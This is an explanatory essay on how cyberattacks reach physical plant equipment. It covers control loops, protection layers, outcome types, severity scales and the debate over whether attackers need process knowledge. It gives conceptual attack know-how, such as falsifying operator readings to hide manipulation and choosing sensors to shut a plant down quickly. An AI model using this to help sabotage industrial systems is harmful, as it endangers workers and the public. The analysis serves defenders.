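# Disruption and engineered destruction in cyberattacks on industrial plants

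## How does a cyberattack reach physical equipment?

Factories, power stations, refineries and waterworks run their machinery with operational technology (OT), the computers, networks and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. OT is distinct from the information technology (IT) of the office, which handles email, invoices and records. An intruder in an office network can steal or delete data, but one in an OT network may be able to keep operators from seeing what the plant is doing, halt production, spoil the product, wreck machines or release something toxic.

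Cyberattacks that affect physical equipment are uncommon, but several are well documented. *Consider the consequences* (Wyman, 2017), a paper from the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, cites two of the best known. The Stuxnet virus, discovered in 2010, destroyed up to 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. A small, ordinary process is enough to show how an attack that begins in software can reach physical equipment, as both of these did.

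### A heated tank

An imaginary factory has a closed steel tank that holds 10,000 litres of water. A 100-kilowatt electric heater keeps the water at 60 °C for use elsewhere in the factory. The tank's parts are standard.

In a factory's hot-water tank, a thermometer in the wall serves as the sensor. It sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and heaters. The controller compares the reading with the set point, the temperature the engineers want, and calculates how hard the heater should run. It sends the result to an actuator, the device that acts on the process, which here is the heater's power switch. The water warms or cools, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the controller calculates again. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this control loop in its 2023 guide to operational technology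 (OT) security and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested, so a second loop that tracks demand for hot water across the factory might supply the tank's set point.

A controller acts on physical equipment through its outputs, which are electrically quite simple. Some open or close a circuit to turn a motor or heater on or off. Others vary a current or voltage, for example to open a valve to 75 per cent. Wyman observes that every command with a physical result, good or bad, has to pass through an output. An attacker can therefore affect the equipment in two ways, by getting a false command to the output or by stopping a proper one from arriving.

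Operators mostly work one level up, at a screen that shows the temperature, its history and any alarms, and lets them change the set point. The screen depends on the controller, which can usually run without it. If the screen goes blank, the loop still keeps the water at 60 °C, but the operators cannot see the true state of the process. This is called a loss of view. If they cannot command the process either, they also have a loss of control. False readings can be worse than a blank screen. NIST warns that they can hide an unauthorised change or lead operators to take a harmful step themselves.

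### What protects the tank

Suppose the heater sticks on. The controller's program normally contains an interlock, a rule that cuts the heater above some temperature. An alarm alerts the operators, who can switch the heater off by hand. A hazardous plant would add a safety system, a separate set of sensors and controllers that brings the process to a safe state when it passes its limits. On the tank, this would mean a second thermometer, a second controller and a second switch. According to Wyman, safety systems are usual only at sites such as nuclear plants, refineries and hazardous chemical plants, so a hot-water tank would more likely have only a simple thermal cut-out.

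The next layers of protection involve no computer. A relief valve on top of the tank has a spring that holds it shut. When the pressure inside overcomes the spring, the valve opens and steam escapes. A low wall around the tank would hold the water if the steel gave way.

A relief valve has no network connection, so an attacker cannot hold it closed over the network. The interlock, the alarm and the safety system all run on software, which an attacker may be able to alter. They should be independent of one another, but Wyman cites two safety specialists, Cusimano and Gruhn, who found that plants often let the safety system share network access with the ordinary controls. A single intrusion might then reach all three. How much these layers of protection reduce the chance of an accident depends on whether they can fail together. Traditional safety studies focused on broken parts and human error,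 and did not examine whether an attacker could cause such a joint failure.

Wyman also recalls an operator who doubted that an attacker could do more damage than he and his colleagues already had. He had a point, since operators often make mistakes, and these usually lead to no more than a ruined batch or an overfilled tank because one layer of protection or another catches the error. An attacker, however, can switch off the alarm first.

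### From the office to the plant floor

For most of industrial history, an attacker would have had to be on site to tamper with equipment. In the Cyber Focus podcast episode *OT Under Threat* (2024), Robert M. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, gave the example of a small dam whose sluice gate workers once opened by hand. Owners then automated such equipment and connected it to their office systems or directly to the internet. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that the move from isolated networks to ones that use internet protocols happened within the past 30 years.

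Companies connected industrial control systems to office networks so that managers could see production figures as they happened and engineers could diagnose faults remotely. Standard computers and operating systems made the connection easy. In a factory with a heated tank, for example, a server might copy the day's temperatures and heater use to the office for planning. NIST notes that this kind of integration leaves operational technology far less isolated than it used to be. An intruder who starts with an office worker's account can look for a machine that communicates with both networks, and from there try to reach the workstation engineers use to program the controller.

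The difficulty of moving from a plant's business network to its industrial network varies a lot. In an interview with Maxey for The Cipher Brief, a security publication, Lee said that in the electricity industry this step is not trivial but can usually be done. He made an exception for nuclear plants, whose industrial networks really are disconnected. CSO Online's *State-affiliated hackers set up for critical OT attacks* (2026) reports that 81 per cent of the sites Dragos assessed had poor separation between office and industrial networks. Dragos sells protection for such networks, and the sites it assesses may not be typical, but even a much lower figure would leave many plants open to attack by this route.

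Pumping stations, pipelines and wind farms are spread over large areas with few staff on site, so owners fit them with remote connections for diagnosis and repair. If such a connection is on the public internet without a strong login, an attacker can use it to bypass the office network. The same would be true of the tank if its supplier had attached a cellular modem to the controller and left the factory password in place. The age of industrial equipment makes this worse. Lee told Cyber Focus that it commonly stays in service for 20 to 40 years, compared with two to five for office computers. Most control protocols also do not check who is sending a command, Wyman writes, so a controller will carry out an attacker's commands as well as its operator's.

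CSO Online reports that a group Dragos calls Kamacite spent four months in 2025 scanning the internet for American industrial devices, including motor drives, operator screens, power meters and cellular gateways. In December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind farms, solar installations and a heat and power plant in Poland. They got in through internet-facing network devices that had default passwords, and the operators could no longer monitor or control their sites.

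### Access and effects

An attack on physical equipment has two parts, reaching the controller and using it to change the physical process, and they require different skills. Caltagirone (2019), in *The Complex World of Offensive ICS Operations*, a post for Dragos, calls them access operations and effects operations. Access operations break into the target's network, while effects operations manipulate industrial devices to deny, degrade, disrupt or destroy people's view or control of a process. In his account, an effects team may be unable to break into a network because its members have spent their time learning industrial equipment. A state might keep separate effects teams for oil refining and power generation, since the two industries have so little in common.

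Lee makes much the same distinction from the defender's side. He told Maxey that breaking into business networks and copying information is the first stage of a campaign, and that he would not call it an attack. Stolen engineering documents alarm him more than stolen passwords do. An attacker needs the documents for the second stage because they explain the plant's physical process, which can differ even between plants that buy identical equipment from the same vendor.

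More recently, Lee has described attackers working in separate teams. At a media briefing in February 2026, covered by Cybersecurity Dive, he said that a group called Sylvanite is "going in and developing the access" for another, Voltzite, which seeks a long-term place in the industrial network. Dragos' *Launched*, an announcement of its annual report, states that the company's staff directly observed the handover. Voltzite overlaps with Volt Typhoon, a group that other researchers link to China. Kamacite similarly gains access for Electrum, the group that Dragos holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts. SANS, a security training organisation, compares the arrangement to the ransomware trade, where some criminals break in and others do the extorting.

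This division of labour is consistent with the idea that causing effects is harder than gaining access, but does not prove it. Caltagirone points out that American law puts intelligence access and military effects under different authorities, which would produce two teams even if both jobs were easy. Access also does not prove that an effect will follow, since a state may want a foothold only in case of war. The field has also widened since 2019, when Caltagirone thought that only states and bodies with similar resources could mount offensive operations of this kind. Lee's 2026 article counts groups with links to criminal organisations among those now studying how plants work.

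The distinction holds up well for a physical reason. Wyman argues that once a false command leaves the controller's output, its consequences are the same whether the attacker carried out a sophisticated intrusion or guessed a password.

### A command that changes nothing

Even if an attacker reaches the tank's controller and sends a command that it accepts, the water in the tank may not change.

Suppose an attacker's command sets a heater to full power. The controller's program recalculates that output on every pass, so it may overwrite the attacker's setting half a second later. In that time, a 100-kilowatt heater delivers 50 kilojoules, enough to warm 10,000 litres of water by about a thousandth of a degree.

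The command may also alter a value that does not affect the heater. A controller's memory holds many values, including readings, copies of those readings for the screen, limits, and settings for a pump removed years ago. If the attacker changes the screen's copy of the temperature, the operators see an odd reading while the water stays at 60 °C. If the attacker changes the set point while a technician is running the heater by hand, the controller does not use the new value. Labels, screen layouts and the controller's program give an attacker some clues, but, as Wyman notes, they do not reveal how the engineers designed the physical side of the loop.

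Even the right value may not be enough. With the heater at full power and no heat lost, the water warms by one degree roughly every seven minutes. It would take about 70 minutes to set off an alarm at 70 °C and more than four and a half hours to boil. Someone would probably notice in that time, and the interlock or the thermal cut-out should switch the heater off well before the water boils. If both failed, the relief valve would still open. A smaller heater on a badly insulated tank might never boil the water, whatever the attacker did to the software.

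When the interlock trips, it shuts off the heater, which saves the tank but leaves the factory without hot water. This prevents an attacker from bursting the tank, but it is enough for one who only wants to stop the factory. That attacker doesn't need to know the tank's volume, the heater's power or the pressure at which the valve lifts.

Specialists in industrial security often treat this kind of knowledge, which they call process comprehension, as the main thing attackers lack. In the tank example, it matters a great deal for engineering destruction and hardly at all for causing disruption. This difference also matters for judging the danger from AI models, because a model that can break into a network may or may not be able to work out what a heater will do to a tank.

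## What kinds of physical outcome are there, and how do they differ in severity?

Nearly all results of attacks on industrial plants fall into six types: loss of view, loss of control, shutdown, product sabotage, equipment destruction and hazardous release. Some don't fit neatly into either disruption or destruction.

### Six outcomes on one tank

On the tank, a loss of view can be a blank screen or one that shows a steady 60 °C while the water is at a different temperature. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains ATT&CK for ICS, a catalogue of attacks on industrial control systems, uses the term only when someone has to go to the equipment and restart it or run it by hand. It calls an interruption that ends when the interference ends a "denial of view", and it separates loss of control from denial of control in much the same way. But how long an interruption lasts is a matter of severity,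 so it is simpler to use "loss" for both.

In a loss of control, an operator tells the heater to switch off, but it stays on. This may not matter while the loop holds 60 °C, but it matters a good deal if the tank springs a leak. In a factory, someone can still walk over and throw the main switch, but this is harder at an unstaffed pumping station an hour's drive away.

In a shutdown, the heater stops because an attacker commands it to, an interlock trips or a worried manager turns it off. Ten thousand litres of water cool slowly, so a short stop may do no harm. But if the water has cooled to 20 °C, the heater takes nearly five hours to reheat it to 60 °C after the engineers fix the fault. Disruption covers shutdown, loss of view and loss of control, all of which leave the process equipment intact.

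Product sabotage also leaves the tank intact. Suppose the factory dyes cloth, and the dye needs water at 60 °C. If an attacker lowers the set point to 50 °C while the screen still shows 60 °C, the cloth may look fine when it leaves the factory and fade after a few washes. No alarm, interlock or relief valve responds, because 50 °C is a safe temperature for the tank. Wyman notes that the analysis of protection layers, which works well for safety hazards, is the wrong tool for lost quality or production.

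Equipment destruction is physical damage, such as a burnt-out heating element or split steel. An attacker may engineer this damage or cause it unintentionally during an attack with another purpose. In *Security of Cyber Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis on attacks against chemical plants, Krotofil (2023) expects that simply overheating a tank will probably only trigger its protections.

In a hazardous release, something dangerous escapes. The tank holds only water, but if it burst at 120 °C, nearly 4 per cent of the water would turn to steam at once and fill about 600 cubic metres. A burst chlorine tank could hurt people well beyond the factory fence. A release can also happen without equipment breaking. In the talk *Mission Kill*, Slowik (2020), then an analyst at Dragos, pointed out that relief valves can create a hazard when they vent hot, high-pressure steam.

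### How existing schemes would classify the faded cloth

MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for ICS* has 12 entries under Impact: manipulation, loss and denial of control; manipulation, loss and denial of view; loss of availability, of protection, of safety, and of productivity and revenue; damage to property; and theft of operational information. The attack on the dye works would be manipulation of control, because the attacker changed a set point, and manipulation of view, because the screen showed the wrong temperature. The matrix has no entry for a spoiled product, but the attack would also be loss of productivity and revenue once customers returned the cloth.

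MITRE does not rank these entries, which mix effects on operators, protective devices, property and income. "Loss of safety" means only that the attacker has compromised a safety system, so it can apply even when nobody is hurt. The catalogue helps defenders describe attacks in the same words, but it is much less useful for judging how severe an attack was.

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) ranks attacks by difficulty. It lists ten types, most of which are a loss, denial or manipulation of view, control or safety. Another, "activation of safety", means tripping the plant's own protections, which stops the plant. The paper describes a simple denial of service as "significantly easier" than manipulating the process in a designed way or keeping the option to attack again. A SANS Institute poster of the scale also separates process effects that the attacker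 can produce with low confidence from those with high confidence. Making a plant produce cloth that passes inspection but fades later would need high confidence, and poisoning a town's water might too, so a scale of difficulty can't show that the poisoning is far worse.

Krotofil sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. The cloth clearly belongs in her first class, production damage, which covers product quality, production rate, operating costs and maintenance work. The main effect of this class is financial. The second class, equipment damage, covers wearing a machine out through overstress and pushing it past its safety limits, and mainly causes downtime. The third, compliance violation, covers safety, pollution and broken contracts. She gives its main effect as publicity, which doesn't describe fatal accidents well, although she also writes that attacks on safety would be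 the most damaging of all. Loss of view and loss of control are not classes in her scheme, presumably because they are ways of causing damage and rarely the attacker's final goal. Krotofil admits that the classes overlap, since a broken machine also stops production.

Wyman's model traces effects in causal order, from the computers through the control system to the physical process, and then to safety, the business and the community. The cloth would appear in the physical layer as off-specification product and in the business layer as lost sales and reputation. In Wyman's example of a misused water pump, the motor may fail and a pipe may break, which may flood nearby homes, contaminate the drinking water and leave firefighters short of water. At each step he asks what could stop the chain, and he argues that effects become harder to contain the further they spread. The model has no scale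 of severity, so it cannot show whether a flooded street is worse than a week without water.

### What counts as severe

The number of people hurt, cost, recovery time, reversibility and the number of sites affected are all reasonable measures of severity, but they often rank outcomes differently. A tiny physical change, for instance, can cause a large financial loss. Krotofil gives relative prices for paracetamol of €1 a kilogram at 98 per cent purity, €5 at 99 per cent and €8,205 at 100 per cent. On those figures, an attacker who lowered the purity of the most expensive grade by one percentage point would destroy almost all of its value without hurting anyone or damaging equipment.

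Recovery time depends partly on how many sites an attack hits. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), an Idaho National Laboratory guide to finding a company's worst possible cyberattacks, describes an electricity company that installs the same control device at every site to simplify its field staff's work. If an attack disabled all the devices, the company might not have enough workers to replace them. An owner may also be able to restart a plant but still not know whether the intruder's changes are gone, and the guide gives this situation its highest mark for lost confidence in the system.

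Freeman and colleagues combine measures like these into a single score. They rate an event as none, low, medium or high (0, 1, 3 or 5) on six criteria, and multiply each rating by a weight. The area affected, duration and breadth of the attack have a weight of 3, confidence in the system and safety have 2, and cost has 1. Their worked example is an accident at a new power station. A power interruption knocked out the control system, two oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine ran down without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million and lost income came to $30 million. The score is

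3(1) + 3(5) + 3(3) + 2(3) + 2(1) + 1(3) = 38

out of a possible 70, or 54 per cent. The area affected rates only 1 because the company could supply its customers by other means.

With the same weights, an accident that killed several workers and had no other effect would score 2 × 5 = 10 points, or 14 per cent. That is about a quarter of the score for a wrecked turbine, but few people would consider the deaths so much less severe. Freeman and colleagues tell companies to set their own weights, and theirs came from electricity specialists, who naturally care about keeping the power on. But any single score depends on such a choice, which the percentage alone doesn't show.

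*Reducing OT Incident Impact Inflation* (Peterson, 2026) presents a score meant to work like the Richter scale for earthquakes. Volunteers from the industry rate an incident's severity, reach and duration from 1 to 10, and the score is the product of the three divided by 100. The Colonial Pipeline stoppage scores 3.9, a ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover 3.7, and the 2015 blackout in Ukraine 2.9. An overflowing water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, which led to congressional hearings, scores 0.0. That seems about right. However, because the score multiplies the ratings, an incident with the highest possible severity and the lowest reach and duration would score just 0.1, even if it killed people. Peterson wants journalists and politicians to have a number within 12 hours, and he says that specialists will need more detail.

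Peterson has also written about a simpler measure, Impacted People Days, which is the number of people affected multiplied by the number of days. An attack on a water supplier in Erris, Ireland, left 160 households without water for two days, which comes to 960 at three people per household. Muleshoe again gets zero because its residents had drinking water throughout. The measure is easy to check, but it leaves out money and physical damage.

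Regulators of hazardous plants have a better approach. *European scale of industrial accidents*, from the French government's industrial accident bureau (BARPI), describes a system that EU member states adopted in 1994. It has 18 parameters with six levels each, and the highest level reached sets the rating. Since 2003, France has reported four separate ratings, which BARPI's *L’évaluation des accidents potentiellement majeurs* lists as dangerous materials, human and social consequences, environmental consequences and economic consequences. A low repair bill therefore cannot offset a death. The scale predates concerns about cyberattacks and would probably not register a blank screen that had no further effects, but rating each kind of harm separately would work just as well for cyberattacks on plants.

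### Engineering as a separate measure

None of these severity scales measures how much the attacker had to know. Freeman and colleagues deliberately leave this out, and their method assumes that the attacker has access, understands the process, and can call on the necessary equipment and expertise. The ruined turbine, which nobody planned to destroy, scores 54 per cent, and it would score the same if a team of engineers had spent a year planning its destruction.

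An attack that took great effort can also do little harm. Slowik examined two attacks that malfunctioned, one on Ukraine's power grid in 2016 and one on the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. In both cases the attackers seem to have wanted physical damage. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, the Ukrainian attack cut 200 megawatts of power for an hour and a quarter, a shorter blackout than the one the year before. The Saudi plant shut down, which was expensive but far less serious than what the attackers apparently intended. Severity therefore has to be a measure of what happened rather than what was intended. According to BARPI, French rules make a similar distinction between accidents, which did harm, and incidents, which could have done. Peterson's two highest scores went to ransomware cases, and criminals can stop a company with ransomware while knowing nothing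 about its machinery.

An intruder may even cause an effect by accident. Assante and Lee warn that merely scanning an industrial network for devices can make communication cards fail, so a spy could leave operators unable to monitor the plant.

Knowledge of the target can still make an attack more severe. Slowik gives the example of a physical attack, the 2019 drone and missile strike on the Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq. The attackers concentrated on the equipment that removes sulphur from crude oil, without which much of the country's output is hard to sell, and largely ignored the storage tanks. He argues that this choice multiplied the economic damage from a limited strike. The same reasoning should apply to an attacker choosing which of a plant's controllers to interfere with. Engineering and severity are therefore related, but neither reliably indicates the other, so an account of an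 attack needs to describe both.

The table compares the six outcomes on the five measures of severity, with the engineering in the last column. The entries are judgements about typical plants, and most will have exceptions.

| Outcome | People hurt | Cost | Recovery time | Reversibility | Number of sites | Process engineering needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of view | Rarely, unless operators act on false readings | Low while the process keeps running | Minutes, or weeks if devices need replacing | High | Potentially many with the same equipment | Little for a blank screen, more for believable false readings |
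| Loss of control | Rarely, unless something else goes wrong | Low to moderate | Minutes to weeks | High | Potentially many with the same equipment | Little to block commands |
| Shutdown | Rarely on site, but possibly among people who depend on the output | Rises with every day | Hours to weeks | Usually high, but some materials solidify in the pipes | One to many | Little or none |
| Product sabotage | None for faded cloth, possibly many for a medicine | From one batch to a large recall | Days to months | Low once customers have used the product | Usually one plant, but its customers may be anywhere | Little to spoil a batch openly, much to do it unnoticed |
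| Equipment destruction | Possibly staff nearby | Repairs plus lost output | Weeks to months | Only through repair or replacement | Usually one | Much if engineered, none if unplanned |
| Hazardous release | Possibly many, on site and beyond | Potentially enormous | Months to years | None for deaths, partial for pollution | Usually one, with effects over a wide area | Much if engineered, none if unplanned |

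The six rows are not in strict order of severity. A long shutdown at a plant with no substitute can cost more than a burnt-out heater, and a contaminated medicine can hurt more people than either. The last column does not rise steadily from top to bottom either, because the engineering needed for a single outcome can vary widely. For product sabotage, the clearest example, it depends on whether the attacker minds being found out.

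### Borderline cases

Attacks often have more than one outcome. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) describes a January 2024 attack on a district heating company in Ukraine. MITRE classifies it as both loss of availability, because customers lost their heating, and loss of view, because the attackers replaced the controllers' firmware (their built-in software) with an older version that lacked monitoring. It makes sense to record every outcome and judge severity by the worst.

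An attacker can permanently disable a controller by corrupting its firmware while leaving the machinery it controls unharmed, as happened at some of the Polish energy sites in December 2025. MITRE's "damage to property" could include this, since the entry mentions the breakdown of devices. When the question is how much process knowledge an attack requires, though, a ruined controller belongs under disruption, because an attacker can ruin one without knowing what it runs. The price of a replacement still counts towards cost, and the wait for delivery counts towards recovery time. If the controller ran a water heater, and the heater then burns out because nothing is regulating it, the outcome becomes equipment destruction, and the damage is unplanned unless the attacker expected it.

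An owner may also stop a working plant because an intruder is in the office network and nobody is sure how far the intrusion goes, as Colonial Pipeline's owner did in 2021. This counts as a shutdown because customers lose supply regardless of who gave the order. MITRE's entry for lost productivity and revenue likewise covers losses that begin with an attack on office systems. But the attacker did no process engineering, and the stoppage is not evidence that they could have reached the controllers.

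False readings are the hardest to classify. If the tank's screen shows 40 °C when the water is really at 60 °C, an operator may turn up the heater by hand until the tank bursts. Outcomes are classified by what physically happens, so this is equipment destruction even though the attacker never sent the heater a command. The destruction is engineered if the attacker chose the readings to provoke a particular response, which requires knowledge of the plant's staff and procedures as well as its equipment. It is unplanned if the attacker sent random numbers that happened to confuse the operator.

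In Slowik's interpretation, the 2016 attack in Ukraine was meant to use the operators in a similar way. The malware cut the power, wiped the computers that showed the state of the grid, and tried to disable the devices that protect the lines from faults. He thinks the attackers expected the staff to hurry out and restore the power by hand, as they had the year before, without knowing that the protection was gone. A mistake in the malware kept it from disabling the protective devices, so the attack caused only a short blackout. Slowik infers the attackers' intentions from their code, and the inference is plausible, but it should not change how severe we consider the attack.

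## Where does the claim about process knowledge come from, and which attacks does it cover?

Krotofil and Larsen (2015) made an early version of the claim in *What You Always Wanted and Now Can*, a conference talk on attacking chemical plants. They objected that researchers too often broke into a control system and declared victory without considering the physical process, and warned that "breaking into the system is not the same as breaking the system". An intruder who cannot make the process do what he wants can cause only limited damage.

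### Easy and impossible

Two years later, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) called this missing knowledge "process comprehension" in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*. They begin by noting that people describe attacks on industrial control systems as both easy and impossible. They think security research is partly responsible for the belief that attacks are easy. Researchers kept finding controllers and protocols with no built-in protection, and unintentionally gave the impression that almost anyone could attack a plant.

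They answer that the difficulty depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker can disrupt a plant opportunistically by flooding a device with traffic. A targeted attack, by which they mean changing a process in a chosen way without anyone noticing, is much harder. It requires process comprehension, their term for understanding the physical and digital parts of a plant that keep it delivering its service safely.

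They demonstrated this on a small water system with commercial industrial equipment. The attacker aimed to flood one tank with water from another while everyone watching believed that nothing had changed. Three things could give the attacker away: the local operators' screen, the historian (a database that stores the plant's readings), and a remote unit that had its own level sensor and reported to a distant control room. The researchers assumed that the attacker was already inside the network.

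In one scenario, the attack intercepted messages between the controller and the operators' screen and replaced the real water level with a normal one. This required the screen's configuration, which showed which values the operators could see, and recorded network traffic, which showed what normal values looked like. The engineering drawing of pipes and instruments showed which equipment could move the water and which mechanical safeguards no software could override. The controller's program revealed another safeguard. The remote unit also had to stop communicating, and the plant's service agreements could help an attacker judge when that would seem ordinary.

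In the other scenario, the attacker interfered inside the controller, between its software and its electrical connections, so that the controller read a false water level and passed it on to the screen and the historian. The attacker no longer had to falsify the data for each one separately, but needed deep access to that model of controller and had to know which connection belonged to which instrument. Identifying the connection was easy on a test system with only one active sensor of its kind, but a large plant can have thousands of sensors. The remote unit, which had its own sensor, would still have detected the flood unless the attacker tampered with it as well.

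No single source of information was enough for either attack. A controller program copied from an engineer's workstation included comments explaining what each part did, but the version read directly from the controller could lack all of them, which made it extremely difficult to interpret without the drawings or the screen's configuration. Green and colleagues describe matching the software's labels to the physical equipment as one of the most time-consuming tasks an attacker faces.

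Green and colleagues conclude that an attacker without detailed knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than disruption that operators would detect immediately. They also doubt that a hacktivist or a novice with public tools could manipulate a process in a targeted way and stay hidden. Later writers have broadened this fairly modest conclusion. For example, Rosso, Allodi and colleagues cite it in *A Methodology to Measure the “Cost” of CPS Attacks* as a claim about "most attackers", although Green and colleagues wrote only about attackers with limited resources.

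The paper also demonstrates an attack rather than measuring how much knowledge one requires. Three specialists listed the information they had used, but nobody without that information tried the same attack and failed. Much of the work went into hiding the flood. An attacker who did not mind being seen could have ignored the screen, the historian and the remote unit, and needed to know only how to move the water and get past the safeguards. An operator might then have stopped the pump in time, however.

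Green and colleagues make a similar distinction when they consider attacks on many sites. Even two similar waterworks differ in size, equipment and configuration, so an attacker would have to study each one before manipulating its process. But a simple attack that takes a device offline might work wherever the same device is installed.

### Where process comprehension enters an attack

Krotofil's thesis treats process comprehension as part of a five-stage attack: access, discovery, control, damage and cleanup. Larsen outlined these stages in 2006 but did not describe what an attacker does in each, so Krotofil worked this out from experiments and observation.

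The access stage is much like breaking into any other network. Process comprehension begins in the discovery stage, when the attacker works out how the plant is laid out and run, and Krotofil considers it the hardest and slowest part of that stage. Two plants that make the same chemical may have pumps from different suppliers, which affects the size of the pipes and tanks and, in turn, the control loops and the programs that run them.

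In the control stage, the attacker has to find out how the process responds to changes, and can learn some of this only from the running plant, not from documents. Many processes respond out of proportion to a change, and two control loops can work against each other. A loop that engineers tuned for one temperature range may behave erratically outside it. Experimenting on a live plant risks setting off alarms, and Krotofil knows of no well-established way to avoid this.

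An attacker who can control a process still has to find a way to damage it, which isn't obvious even to engineers. Krotofil describes a group of engineers who were asked to attack a cookie factory and all suggested some version of adding too much salt. In a real food factory, the damage occurred when the emergency flushing system failed and product clogged the pipes. She also worked with the iTrust research centre on an attack meant to break a filter in a water treatment plant. They used the drawings to find a possible method, and the pressure difference across the filter rose from about 12 to 98 kilopascals. According to the filter's documentation, that was not enough to damage it.

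In the cleanup stage, the attacker tries to make investigators blame an operator or a faulty part, which requires some knowledge of how the staff work. The attacker therefore starts building process comprehension in the discovery stage and keeps adding to it until the end.

Not every attack needs all five stages. In Krotofil's example, the attacker has the unusually demanding goal of causing financial losses at a simulated chemical plant over a long period without anyone suspecting an attack. She writes that an attacker without detailed knowledge will probably cause no more than "a nuisance", such as the overheated tank that only triggers its protections, but a factory could lose a day's production to that nuisance. She also notes that degrading a process is easier than damaging it and therefore poses a higher risk.

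### Why a destroyer needs the controls to work

Ralph Langner, a German security consultant known for his analysis of Stuxnet, argues that anyone who wants to misuse a physical process needs the control system in full working order, because it moves the valves and motors. He calls crashing the controllers "a foolish beginner's mistake". He illustrates this with a scene from Tom Clancy's thriller *Threat Vector*, in which a hacker offers to physically ruin an American oil company. When Chinese officials ask whether he means to shut down its computers, the hacker replies that he needs them.

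For engineered destruction, this is mostly right. An attacker who crashes the controller of a heated tank can no longer use it to hold the water at a dangerous temperature or to send the operators a believable false reading. But crashing the controller is not a mistake if the attacker only wants to leave the factory without hot water. Langner reaches his conclusion partly by definition, since he reserves the term "cyber-physical attack" for attacks on the equipment or process. He also thinks that discussions pay too much attention to downtime. He explains why destruction is difficult, but gives no reason to think that stopping a plant is difficult or unimportant.

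### How the claim is used now

Security specialists still use process knowledge to explain why attacks succeed or fail. *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a review by the Russian company Kaspersky's industrial security team, Kaspersky ICS CERT, describes many recent attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". The team was surprised that the attackers who damaged refrigeration equipment at an Israeli food plant understood it so well. The review contrasts today's attackers with the makers of fast16, malware from 2005 that subtly altered simulations of nuclear explosions. Fast16's makers understood their subject almost as well as Stuxnet's makers understood theirs. Kaspersky expects AI tools to soon close the gap between ordinary attackers and such specialists.

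But "timid, lazy, or clumsy" describes more than a lack of engineering knowledge. A timid attacker may fear retaliation, a lazy one may not care enough to finish the attack, and a clumsy one may be a bad programmer.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*, a news article about the Kaspersky review, treats knowledge as the deciding factor in whether attackers destroy machines. This is a reasonable explanation of why they rarely do, since an attacker who can easily send commands to a controller still needs engineering to know which command will destroy a machine. But the article ends by extending the explanation beyond destruction, saying that a lack of such knowledge is why most attempts on industrial systems in the past 20 years "ended as nuisances".

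The article's examples do not support the broader claim. Malware aimed at Israeli water plants deleted itself because of a programming error, although its sabotage functions were also unfinished. In the United States, attackers used a manufacturer's own software to reach exposed controllers and then showed operators false data. This would count as manipulation of view in MITRE's catalogue, and nothing in the article suggests that it required much knowledge of the plants. The article also describes an AI model that identified an industrial gateway in a Mexican water utility's network, and calls this "exactly the ingredient" that attackers had lacked. Recognising a gateway may help an attacker gain access, but it does not show how the pumps behind it work.

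Other Kaspersky publications make industrial attacks sound less difficult. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity Q2 2026* (2026) lists 163 incidents that victims publicly confirmed in three months. The incidents it describes in detail include stoppages at makers of electronics, jewellery, sugar and textiles, several after ransomware attacks. According to the overview, the organisations worst affected by attacks on their control systems were those that had neglected security, mainly for economic reasons. Evgeny Goncharov, head of Kaspersky ICS CERT, said in Security MEA's *Kaspersky Reports Rise in Cyberattacks on Manufacturing Sector* that targeting a company's operational technology "is not rocket science", and linked this to costly factory shutdowns.

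Industrial attacks still look both easy and impossible, nine years after Green and colleagues described the puzzle. Both descriptions can be true if "easy" refers mainly to shutdowns and "impossible" mainly to planned destruction or hidden manipulation.

Rosso and colleagues tested the role of knowledge by collecting publicly reported incidents since 2010 in which attackers had caused a physical effect, and rating the knowledge each attack involved. The lowest rating meant that ordinary IT skills were enough, the middle rating that the attacker knew about industrial devices or the general type of process, and the highest that the attacker understood how one particular control system acted on one particular process. They found that some attacks had needed only IT skills. When attackers needed specialist knowledge, it was mostly to gather and interpret data about the plant and to interfere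 with its process, and rarely to break in. Attacks on building automation, such as heating and ventilation, required relatively little specialist knowledge.

The number of incidents is small, and public reports often omit technical details. The study also excludes cases in which the victim's response to the attack caused the physical effect, as at Colonial Pipeline, so it probably understates how often attackers stop plants without knowing how they work.

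### A fast shutdown from one diagram

The most direct challenge to the 2017 paper is *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues, 2022). It notes that most research argues or assumes that a successful attack requires detailed knowledge of the plant, and it examines how well an attacker could do with only a single abstract diagram.

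The paper's imaginary attacker can already falsify the readings of any one sensor, and the paper does not consider how. The diagram shows which sensors and set points feed into which control functions, and which valves or other devices those functions drive, but not whether a sensor measures temperature or pressure. The attacker wants to shut down the plant as quickly as possible. They have no simulator, and they get only one attempt because the operators would investigate afterwards.

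To choose a sensor, the researchers borrowed an idea from software engineering. Programmers regard certain structures as signs of poor design, such as a single value on which too many parts of a program depend. The researchers searched the diagram for similar structures because they thought false data would do the most harm there.

The tests used the Tennessee Eastman plant, a simulated chemical plant from 1993 that researchers often use to study process control. The 748 simulations covered two control designs, and a choice counted as "near-optimal" if it was among the three fastest ways to stop the plant. In the design with 16 sensors, the method selected one whose fixed false reading stopped the plant in less than 12 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the fastest sensor.

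The method did less well on the second design, which had ten sensors. It selected three, of which one or two were near-optimal targets, depending on the false value. In the worst case, an attacker who picked one of the three at random had a 33 per cent chance of a near-optimal attack, barely better than the 30 per cent chance from picking any of the ten. Attacks on any of the three did at least stop the plant, while attacks on three of the other seven did not.

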